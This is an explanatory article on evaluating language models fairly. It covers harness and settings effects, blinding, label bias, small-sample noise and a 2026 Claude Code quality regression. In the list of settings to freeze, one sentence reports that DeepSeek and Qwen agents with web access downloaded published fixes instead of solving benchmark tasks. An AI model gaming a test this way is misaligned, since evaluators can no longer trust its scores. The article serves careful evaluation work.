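# Can prompts and presentation make a weaker AI model look better? How to compare models with blinding and controlled tasks

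## What an informal judgement of a model mixes together

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, including computer code, in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them. New models come out every few months, so people who use them for work keep having to decide which is better. Most try a few and form an impression.

Prompts and presentation can be enough to make an informal judgement favour the weaker model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Habba and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker model from the same company, on short programming problems. The judges were language models instructed to choose the answer that would suit a particular kind of user. When that user was a beginning student, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons with the problems in their original terse wording, 6% after a neutral rewording that served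 as a control, and 77% after a model rewrote the problems the way such a student might ask them. When the user was an experienced developer, rewriting the problems to match lowered GPT-5.1's win rate from 91% to 58%. Rewriting changed the result much less between two models of the Qwen family, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which models are compared.

Evaluators can reduce the error by hiding the models' names, formatting the answers similarly, running both models in the same software, and setting tasks that have a right answer. Each precaution addresses only part of the problem.

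Itzhak and colleagues also asked 51 volunteers, nearly all technical, how they try out models. About 82% had done so informally, and 92% named correctness among their most important criteria. But only 39% run the same prompt more than once, about half make up their prompts as they go, and 10% keep a consistent set. An *informal judgement* is a verdict reached this way, through ordinary use, without fixed tasks, hidden model names or a rule for counting results.

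### From the request to the answer on the screen

Strictly speaking, the *model* is only the trained network. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function that maps a context to an output. It carries nothing over from one call to the next unless another program includes the earlier text in the new context.

That other program is the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies instructions and tools, manages its context, retries after failures and determines when to stop. This use of the word is recent; *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four required parts: a loop that calls the model repeatedly, an interface to tools, management of the context, and control mechanisms. The part of a harness made of text,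 such as added instructions, roles or staged prompts, is the *prompt scaffold*, though many writers, including the research organisation Epoch AI, use "scaffold" for the whole harness. The model, harness and settings together make up a *system*, and users only ever interact with the whole system.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming assistant, prepares a request for the model. When a user asks it to add a diagram to a project's README file, for example, Codex puts a lot of other text in front of the request: general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the program may do on the machine, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the current folder. The general instructions are specific to the model, so someone who picks a different model from the menu also changes the prompt scaffold, and is comparing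 the combination of model and scaffold.

The request then goes to whoever runs the model, along with settings such as how much reasoning effort the model should spend. These settings do not always arrive. Epoch AI found one hosting service that did not get the correct effort setting from an intermediary, so an open model performed the same at all three of its effort levels. Other services cut answers off early.

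Sometimes the answer comes from a different model than the one the user selected. Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and its own apps sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the programming assistant Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log but did not mark the answer. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic does label the answer with the model that wrote it, but after a switch the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back.

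Often the model's first output is a request to run a command. Codex runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness determines every step here: what input the model receives, how to read a malformed output, whether to retry, what to summarise and when to stop. According to Epoch AI, changing only the harness can move a model's score on one coding benchmark by as much as 15 percentage points.

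Codex sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, and replaces it with a condensed version when it grows too long. This history can itself reduce accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small and long-outdated model, fell within the first 20 turns although the tasks got no harder. The replies stayed coherent as accuracy fell, so a reader judging by fluency would have noticed little. A user who tries one model at the end of a long session and its rival in a fresh window may be seeing the effect of the session rather than a difference between the models.

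Last, the harness affects what the user sees. A programming tool's main product is often a set of edited files, but each turn ends with a message to the user, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Someone who reads only that message is judging the model's report on its work rather than the files. The model's name usually appears nearby and can influence their judgement.

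### Misjudging the answer, miscrediting the model

An informal judgement of a model can go wrong in two ways. The evaluator may misjudge the answers, for example by mistaking length for quality or a confident tone for correctness. Or the evaluator may correctly find that one system is better but credit its model when the difference comes from the harness or the settings.

The GPT-5.1 experiment is close to the first of these. Itzhak and colleagues inspected the answers by hand and found that GPT-5.1 tended to reply briefly with a solution, while GPT-OSS-20B gave wordy, tutor-like explanations. An answer won automatically if it was the only one of the two to pass the problem's tests, so the lopsided results must have come mostly from pairs in which both answers passed or both failed, where style decided the winner. A student who wants explanations can reasonably prefer the wordy model, but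 would be wrong to conclude that it is more capable.

People fall back on judging an answer's style because checking its substance takes a lot of work. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke observes that nobody can judge a model's solution without also engaging with the problem. He compares the evaluator to a mediocre chess player who loses to both early 1980s engines and modern ones, and might well conclude that chess programs had stopped improving. When both models exceed the evaluator's knowledge, the evaluator is left comparing mostly how the answers are presented.

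Miscrediting had a very public case in the spring of 2026. Users of Claude Code complained for weeks that Claude had got worse, and Fortune (2026) reported on the anger. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because in high mode the program sometimes seemed to freeze.
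- On March 26 it shipped a bug. After a session had sat idle for an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money. It went on clearing it at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep final responses under about 100 words unless the task needed more, and the text between tool calls under about 25. When the company later tested the prompt line by line, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

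Anthropic had undone all three by April 20. Developers who used the models directly through the company's API were never affected. So users were right that the product had got worse, but some wrongly blamed the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, also concluded that the problems were real and were in the harness. The episode is also some evidence in favour of informal judgement, since Anthropic's own evaluations at first failed to reproduce what users were reporting.

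How much this misplaced credit matters depends on what the evaluator wants. Someone choosing an off-the-shelf programming assistant gets the whole system and may not care which part deserves the credit. It matters more to a company that plans to build the model into its own software, because the company will use the model without the assistant's harness.

### What a few tries can show

Even an evaluator who marks every answer correctly can rank two models in the wrong order after testing them on only a few tasks. Suppose model A solves 90% of the tasks a user cares about, model B solves 70%, and the user gives each of them three tasks. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, A solves all three about 73% of the time and B about 34%. Counting all possible scores, A beats B only about 53% of the time, they tie about 36% of the time, and B beats A about 11% of the time.

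So the trial identifies the better model only slightly more than half the time. Ties are also a problem, because a user who sees equal scores still wants a verdict and will probably base it on tone, length or reputation. Real gaps between models are often smaller than this one. Zhang and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which six leading models, all run in the same harness, scored within five percentage points of each other.

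Chance can also make a steady model seem to decline. If a model solves 90% of its tasks and a large number of new users each try ten tasks in the first week, about 35% of them will see no failures, and people tend to post about a flawless week. Over their next thirty tasks, these same users should expect three failures each, and 96% of them will see at least one. The model will seem to them to have gone from perfect to unreliable, although its success rate has stayed at 90%. The reverse must happen too, but users who have a bad first week may go back to their old model before their results improve.

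First verdicts do sometimes come out too low. Goedecke recalls that the consensus at GPT-5's launch was that it was not a strong model. Three months later GPT-5-Codex was his preferred model for programming. (That is a derivative of GPT-5 and not the same model, so longer acquaintance explains only part of the turnaround.)

Rising expectations produce the same feeling of decline, and the evidence for this is unusually good. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The researchers kept only pairs in which neither model's version changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs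 that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

A change in who was voting cannot explain the whole rise, because the rise also appears among votes by the same visitor. Harder prompts might explain it, and the public log contains no prompt text that would settle the question. But the rise remained after controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and it also appeared on easy English prompts. Someone who feels that a favourite model has got worse may therefore be noticing a real fault, as the Claude Code users were, the end of a lucky run, or a change in their own standards, and these are hard to tell apart in ordinary use.

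### Which precaution works against which error

*Blinding* means keeping the evaluator from knowing which model produced which answer. It guards specifically against misjudging answers because of a model's reputation.

In a *pairwise comparison*, an evaluator sees two answers to the same request and judges which is better. This also helps prevent misjudgement, because the evaluator doesn't have to compare each answer with a remembered standard. It was this standard that changed in the Arena votes. During 2024, "both are bad" votes rose, but Chen and colleagues found no trend in the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner.

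Neither of these stops a voter from preferring the longer answer. A *checkable task* can avoid this problem because a person or a program can mark its result right or wrong without relying on taste. Coding benchmarks work this way when they run the model's code against a suite of tests, as Epoch AI describes.

None of them prevents miscrediting. When two products are compared in a blinded vote or on a suite of tests, a better harness can still make the weaker model win. Separating the model's effect from the harness's requires a *controlled comparison*, a test in which only the thing under study differs between the two sides. To compare models, that means using the same tasks, harness and settings for both. *What makes a harness a harness* raises, but does not answer, the question of how to measure the harness's contribution separately from the model's.

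## Decide whether to compare models or whole systems

Someone who asks which of two models is better could mean any of three things:

1. Which model is better when both run in the same harness?
2. Which model is better when each runs in a harness tuned for it?
3. Which product is better as sold?

Each question needs its own test, and the answers can disagree, so the evaluator has to choose one before starting.

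### What speaks for each question

Of these tests, only the one with a shared harness keeps everything but the model the same. It suits someone who plans to build a model into their own software, and it takes fairly little work, because the evaluator sets up one harness and swaps the model. It is also surprisingly rare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) looked at earlier results on nine benchmarks for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. Only two of the nine had results for four or more of the models on the paper's list in the same harness.

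The usual objection to a shared harness is that it may suit one of the models better, and there is good evidence that this happens. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus-2, a plain harness that gives every model only a command line, with OpenAI's own Codex CLI. GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, almost exactly the 51.6% Anthropic had reported. Sharing Terminus-2 therefore lowered GPT-5's score much more than Opus 4.5's. Zhang and colleagues accept a single shared harness as a valid test if the evaluator names it. Alternatively, they suggest running every model in several harnesses and reporting how often the ranking changes.

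Tuning a harness for each model answers the objection, since each model gets its best chance. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code, rather than a standard harness, to judge the limits of what current models can do. But tuning takes work, and it is hard to tell when two models have had equal amounts of it. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and did less for the others, so comparing their scores partly measures the engineers' effort. Epoch AI also warns that tuning the harness for each model risks fitting it to the test. An evaluator can limit both problems by giving each model the same number of hours of tuning, on practice tasks that do not count towards the score.

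A shortcut is to run each model in several existing harnesses and keep its best score, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest for measuring maximum capability. Both models then need the same number of tries, because the best of five noisy scores is higher on average than the best of two.

A buyer needs a comparison of products as sold, because it includes the default settings, price and waiting time that come with each product. But the result goes out of date quickly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses. The result is also a poor guide to how the model would perform in other software.

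### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B in a plain harness and in a tuned one, and counts how many of 100 tasks each combination solves.

| | Plain harness | Tuned harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 52 | 66 |

Model A scores 8 points higher than model B in the plain harness and 4 points higher in the tuned one. But someone who has used A in the plain harness, where it scores 60, and B in the tuned one, where it scores 66, prefers B.

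The model effect is the average advantage of A over B, (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 points. The harness effect is the average gain from tuning. A gains 10 points and B gains 14, so the average is 12. The interaction is the difference between those two gains, 4 points, which means that tuning helps B more than it helps A. (Some textbooks halve this number.)

The misleading comparison gives B a lead of 6 points, which is the harness effect minus the model effect (12 − 6). If the evaluator had tested A in the tuned harness and B in the plain one, A would have led by 18 points (12 + 6). In any such grid, a weaker model in the tuned harness beats a stronger model in the plain one whenever the average harness effect is larger than the average model effect. Also testing B in the plain harness would have exposed the mistake.

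The interaction doesn't change the ranking here, because A scores higher in both harnesses. If tuning had raised B by more than 18 points instead of 14, B would have overtaken A in the tuned harness, and which model was better would have depended on the harness.

Changing the harness has reversed the ranking of two real models. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team ran it in a shared harness called CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in that harness, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 reached 78%, more than 30 points ahead of Opus 4.1, which did almost 10 points worse than in CORE-Agent. The team could not say why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions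 may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one.

### Studies that found large harness effects

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a pre-registered test, meaning that the predictions and method were recorded before the data were collected. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, three times each, in three harnesses. The first, ReAct, was a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a full plan before it could use any tools.

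Claude Opus 4.7 had the widest gap, at 28 points. It got 56% of the harder questions right in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points.

Stronger models do not necessarily depend less on the harness. Starace had predicted that they would, and on the easier questions Anthropic's three models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the statistical test over all the questions went against the prediction.

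However, there are reasons to discount the 28-point figure. The harnesses had different tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it lacked their text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two harnesses with identical tools helped Opus by almost the same amount, so the tools may have mattered more than the way the harnesses divided the work. In addition, 348 of the 6,255 planned runs never finished, mainly because of a software fault that affected only Anthropic's models. The 28-point figure excludes the runs with that fault, and counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, but most people would turn it on for hard questions.

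SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark from Scale AI, tests models on substantial changes to real software projects. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it in Scale's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the spread among the six leading models in the standard harness.

Other teams got different scores from the same model. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports only 49.75% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Joobandi was writing for Augment Code, whose rival product came first with 51.80%. Two scores for the same model in the same product therefore differ by almost 6 points, and the difference must come from versions, settings, machines or luck. Conditions also varied within Scale's own board. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, points out that some entries had a limit of 50 turns and others had 250, and that the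 top three used a different harness from the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a reversal on SWE-bench Pro, where adding WarpGrep, a helper that searches the code for the main model, changed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The data come from Morph, which makes WarpGrep and says it adds 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model tested. Gains that similar can reorder two models that both use WarpGrep only if their scores were already within about a tenth of a point of each other. Otherwise, the reversal compares one model with WarpGrep to the other without it, which is the mistake from the two-by-two example and does not show that WarpGrep suits MiniMax better.

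The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has some of the widest gaps between harnesses. On its 50 coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness designed for repairing code, and 34% in a generalist harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on these tasks. On a web-browsing benchmark with two specialised harnesses, Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

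### Studies that found small ones

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source coding harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the 8-point gap came close to being distinguishable from chance.

With either model, the harness OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) per solved task as the harness Goose. The harnesses count tokens slightly differently, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. The harnesses also tended to fail in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose usually stopped when stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode was more likely to run out of time. A user might reasonably care more about how a harness fails than about a few points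 of success rate, since a wrong solution that looks finished takes work to catch.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether METR's plain harnesses were holding models back. It compares those harnesses with Claude Code and Codex on METR's usual measure, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. When METR resampled the results for Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the ReAct harness in 50.7% of samples, which is almost exactly even. Codex beat METR's harness for GPT-5 in only 14.5% of samples. One possible reason is that the products are designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

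Unlike most earlier studies, Liu and Han reran the same combinations of model and harness. They tested seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, rerunning the same combination typically changed the result on 13% of the tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so the total scores changed less.

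Some published harness gaps are probably noise, since most come from a single run of each combination of model and harness. In a small example from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one harness option cut the score of GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, from 67% to 40%, and moved it from a tie with Claude Haiku 4.5 to last place. But when the researchers reran another model with nothing changed, its score moved by 13 points.

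Liu and Han did find real effects in some pairings of model and harness. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on 445 tasks, probably because some of the model's replies hit a length limit and OpenCode does not prompt it to continue. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. No harness was consistently better across the seven models. Depending on the model, the most expensive harness cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to 3 or 4 times as much.

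These studies conflict less than they seem to. The small gaps mostly come from comparing mature coding harnesses on the work they were designed for, while the large ones tend to involve a generalist harness, unequal tools or instructions that did not suit the model. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when it moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, but moving from ReAct to Claude Code made no measurable difference on METR's tasks. With the same model, two well-known coding harnesses will probably differ more in cost than in success rate. A newly written harness is more likely to be holding the model back.

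### Whether the order of the models survives

Shifting scores would matter less if the models kept their order, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. Ndzomga used data from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations to try to predict results on a full benchmark from a small selection of its tasks. When the harness changed, predictions of the scores got worse, but predictions of the rank order stayed stable.

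Ndzomga ranked agents, each a model in some harness, and asked whether fewer tasks would give the same ranking. The result does not show that model A stays ahead of model B when both move to a new harness. Gundlach and colleagues checked this more directly with Holistic Agent Leaderboard data. The models largely kept their order on some benchmarks, such as one for scientific programming, but on most the order changed substantially.

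*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of rankings of whole systems and of models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the measured differences contain no noise. Across the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models.

Their formula for the models shows where the trouble comes from:

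reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance from some models being better suited to particular tasks, and H is the variance from some models being better suited to particular harnesses. R is the remaining variance, t is the number of tasks, and h is the number of harnesses. The formula leaves out any harness effect that is equal for every model, because it cannot change their order. In the two-by-two example, the 12-point harness effect would be left out and only the interaction would count.

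Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term but does not change H/h. On one web-browsing benchmark, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, and the gain would be no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. So an evaluator who wants to rank models and has already run a fair number of tasks in one harness may learn more from repeating those tasks in a second harness than from adding new ones.

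Whether the harness or the model affects results more is a separate question from how often harnesses change the ranking of models. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. Gundlach and colleagues found support for this in the leaderboard's data, where harnesses explained more of the variation in performance for a given price than models did. Liu and Han found that models affected task results more than harnesses did, but their models ranged from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, so a change of model was often a large change in strength. Their result does not refute Zhang and colleagues' claim, which is limited to models of similar strength.

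### The machine also counts

Two tests can use the same model, harness and tasks and still give different scores because they run on different computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with recommended memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setup stopped any run that exceeded the recommendation even for a moment, and the loosest had no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher in the loosest setup.

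Increasing resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Failures caused by the machines fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while these failures fell by only 1.6. The model could now use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

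A tight memory limit can favour one model over another even when both get the same machine. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a full set of standard data-science packages and run out of memory if the limit is tight. Others avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch. The objection to shared harnesses therefore applies to shared computers too.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on public leaderboards until they know the set-ups matched. Its engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the service was slower when busy, but they did not measure this. Running two coding assistants on the same laptop at least gives them the same memory.

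### How Claude Code got worse while the model stayed the same

Three software changes led to the complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026. The model itself had not changed, so this was in effect an accidental experiment on the harness. Anthropic's account explains why the cause was so hard to find.

The changes reached different users at different times. The lower default reasoning effort lasted about five weeks and affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had tested it and found slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The program displayed a notice about the change and let users reverse it, but most kept the default. The bug that made Claude forgetful lasted about two weeks and affected the same two models, but only in sessions that users resumed after a break. The length limit lasted four days and also affected Opus 4.7, which was released the day the limit began. Together,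 the changes looked from outside like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing reports of the decline from the usual variation in user feedback.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One was running only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug also stopped the program from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

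Anthropic added the length limit to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but together with other prompt changes it made the model's code worse. So an instruction about length can also affect quality. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a wider set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which is too small for a user to confirm with a handful of tasks.

Testing the model through the API would have missed all three changes. Testers of the product could have caught the bug, but only if they used the public version and left some sessions idle for an hour. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 in late March with Opus 4.7 on April 17 could not have known whether the model, the default effort or the prompt made the difference, because all three had changed.

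Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to gradually introduce changes that might make the model less capable.

### Settings to record and freeze

An evaluator comparing models in a shared harness should keep the settings below the same for both. If each model has its own tuned harness, the evaluator should still match the limits, the machine and the time spent on tuning. Products tested as sold should keep their default settings, but the evaluator should record them and, where possible, turn off automatic updates until testing ends.

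- The exact name and version of the model, and the service that runs it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that intermediaries may serve a compressed version. Even the type of connection can matter: according to Epoch AI, the company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.
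- The reasoning effort, the sampling settings (which control how random the output is) and the maximum length of a reply. "High" effort need not mean the same amount of reasoning at two companies. Turning it up for both models is not a safe default either, since Kapoor and colleagues saw no gain in accuracy from more effort in 21 of 36 comparisons.
- The version of the harness, with its full system prompt, its tools and any instructions the user has saved.
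- The limits on steps, tokens and time, and the point at which the harness condenses a long conversation.
- Access to the internet. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix, so they discarded those runs and blocked the network.
- The memory and processing power, including both the guaranteed amount and the point at which the system stops a run.
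- The rule for runs that crash. Starace's widest gap was 28 points or 14 depending on this choice.
- The dates of the runs and the number of reruns. Even when Liu and Han compared two harnesses task by task, 45 tasks would reveal a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they could expect to detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

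## Hide which model is which

Even with every setting frozen, knowing which answers came from the famous model can change an evaluator's ratings. Evaluators judge an answer partly by whether it was better or worse than they expected from that model. The name also affects what they look for, so an odd phrase may seem subtle from a model they admire and clumsy from one they don't. If they are chatting with the models rather than reading finished answers, the names can also change what they ask, so the two models get different questions.

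Experiments on names and labels have found effects ranging from large to almost none. Comparing them gives some idea of when hiding the names matters most.

### One model under different descriptions

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment with language models. In it, 162 paid online participants in the United States each used one of six models: three generations of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, or three of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, each participant saw a landing page for a model from the same company, giving the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for 54 participants, a stronger model for another 54, and a weaker one for the other 54. Someone chatting with GPT-3.5 might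 therefore believe it was GPT-5.

Everyone did the same three tasks with their model. They recreated a target picture by describing it, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms. They rated the model before the first task and again after the last. The average ratings before use were:

| Model described on the page | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
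|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real one | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.25 points for usefulness and 0.67 for intelligence. It narrowed after people used the model, as those who had expected a weaker model raised their ratings and those who had expected a stronger one lowered theirs. Ratings changed more when the description was further from the truth. Morabito and colleagues write that the gap did not fully close. But they report only how far the ratings moved, without the final averages or a test of whether the remaining gap could be due to chance, so the size of the effect after a session of use is uncertain.

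The starting gap is also hard to explain from the paper's description of the procedure, in which participants fill in the first questionnaires before they see the landing page. In that order, the page could not have influenced their answers. The description is probably a mistake, since Morabito and colleagues treat the page as coming first everywhere else, but the whole comparison depends on the order.

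The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work. GPT-5 graded each participant's submission, and people who had used a stronger model got higher grades regardless of the description on the landing page. In a regression that included both, the effect of the real model was about three times that of the description (0.44 against 0.14), and only the effect of the real model was statistically significant. Pictures were an exception. Their grades hardly differed because the same image generator made all of them.

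The grade of people's work also predicted almost nothing about how their opinion of a model changed. Their opinion rose if the model had met their expectations and if they felt more capable after working with it. There are two reasons to be cautious about using this result against user ratings. First, asking whether a model met someone's expectations is close to asking whether their opinion of it rose. Second, the grades were noisy, so they could fail to predict opinions even if people did respond to quality. The grades' correlation with human raters' scores was only about 0.30, though human raters agreed with one another no better than that.

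The descriptions also changed how people prompted, mainly on the acronyms. Participants who expected a strong model sent more, shorter messages, apparently asking repeatedly for something better. Those who expected a weak model wrote longer messages and more often built on its suggestions. Acronyms from the group expecting a strong model were about twice as close to the model's own wording. Everyone did this task last, so the difference may be due to the task's open-endedness or to the time participants had already spent with the model. An evaluator who chats with two named models may treat them differently without noticing. Writing the prompts in advance and sending the same ones to both models prevents this.

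### Whether this discredits public leaderboards

A flattering launch post cannot sway a voter's choice between two answers if the voter doesn't know which one came from the model it promotes. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure how expectations are managed "at least as much as the model itself", but their experiment does not support this for leaderboards with blind votes. Each participant used one model and rated it on a scale, whereas voters on Chatbot Arena choose between two unnamed models.

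Even for ratings with visible names, "at least as much" is hard to justify. The paper does not estimate how much the real model changed people's final ratings, so there is nothing to compare with the effect of the description.

Expectations can still influence a blind vote if a voter recognises a model by its style. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding models' identities, but add that this only works when users cannot tell from an answer which model wrote it.

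Their warning applies much better to ratings people give inside a product, satisfaction surveys, and posts comparing the model someone used last month with the one they use now. In all of these, people can see the model's name, and they usually see only one model at a time.

### Identical products and swapped labels

Labels can also affect people who try two products one after the other. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (2026), Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically, differing only in details such as colour and font and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which product came first and which was labelled "new", so a liking for one colour could not explain the results.

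Up to 77% of the participants preferred the "new" product, depending on the pair. Among 48 people, that is a split of 37 to 11, which would be very rare if the label had no effect. The label also seems to have improved performance slightly, as people missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse.

The chatbot ratings followed people's preferences rather than the labels. Participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other one, although the two were the same. Some may have happened to get better replies from one of them, because a chatbot's replies vary between tries. But people may also settle on a favourite first and then rate it higher on everything. If so, a colleague who reports that the new model is clearer, smarter and more helpful may be reporting a single overall impression.

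Wanting to please the researcher could explain part of the result. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred whichever of two identical options they believed the researcher had made. A manager who asks staff to try "the new assistant we're thinking of buying" creates the same pressure.

Even a correct label can change a result. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage and asked 556 people which version better matched the intended style. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels that attributed GPT-4's text to Queneau.

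The headline figure is the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels. The comparison with no labels is more useful for deciding whether to hide names, and the shifts there are 7.5 and 6.2 points. Showing the correct labels erased GPT-4's small lead.

Because the two shifts are so similar, they nearly cancel. Let *b* be the share of votes that a text gets without labels, and suppose a correct label lowers it by *d* while a swapped one raises it by *d*. The average of the two labelled results is then

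((*b* − *d*) + (*b* + *d*)) / 2 = *b*

The average of 47.8% and 61.5% is 54.7%, close to the 55.3% that people gave without labels. So a team that has to show names could swap them for half of its evaluators and average the results, but this deceives people, and hiding the names is simpler.

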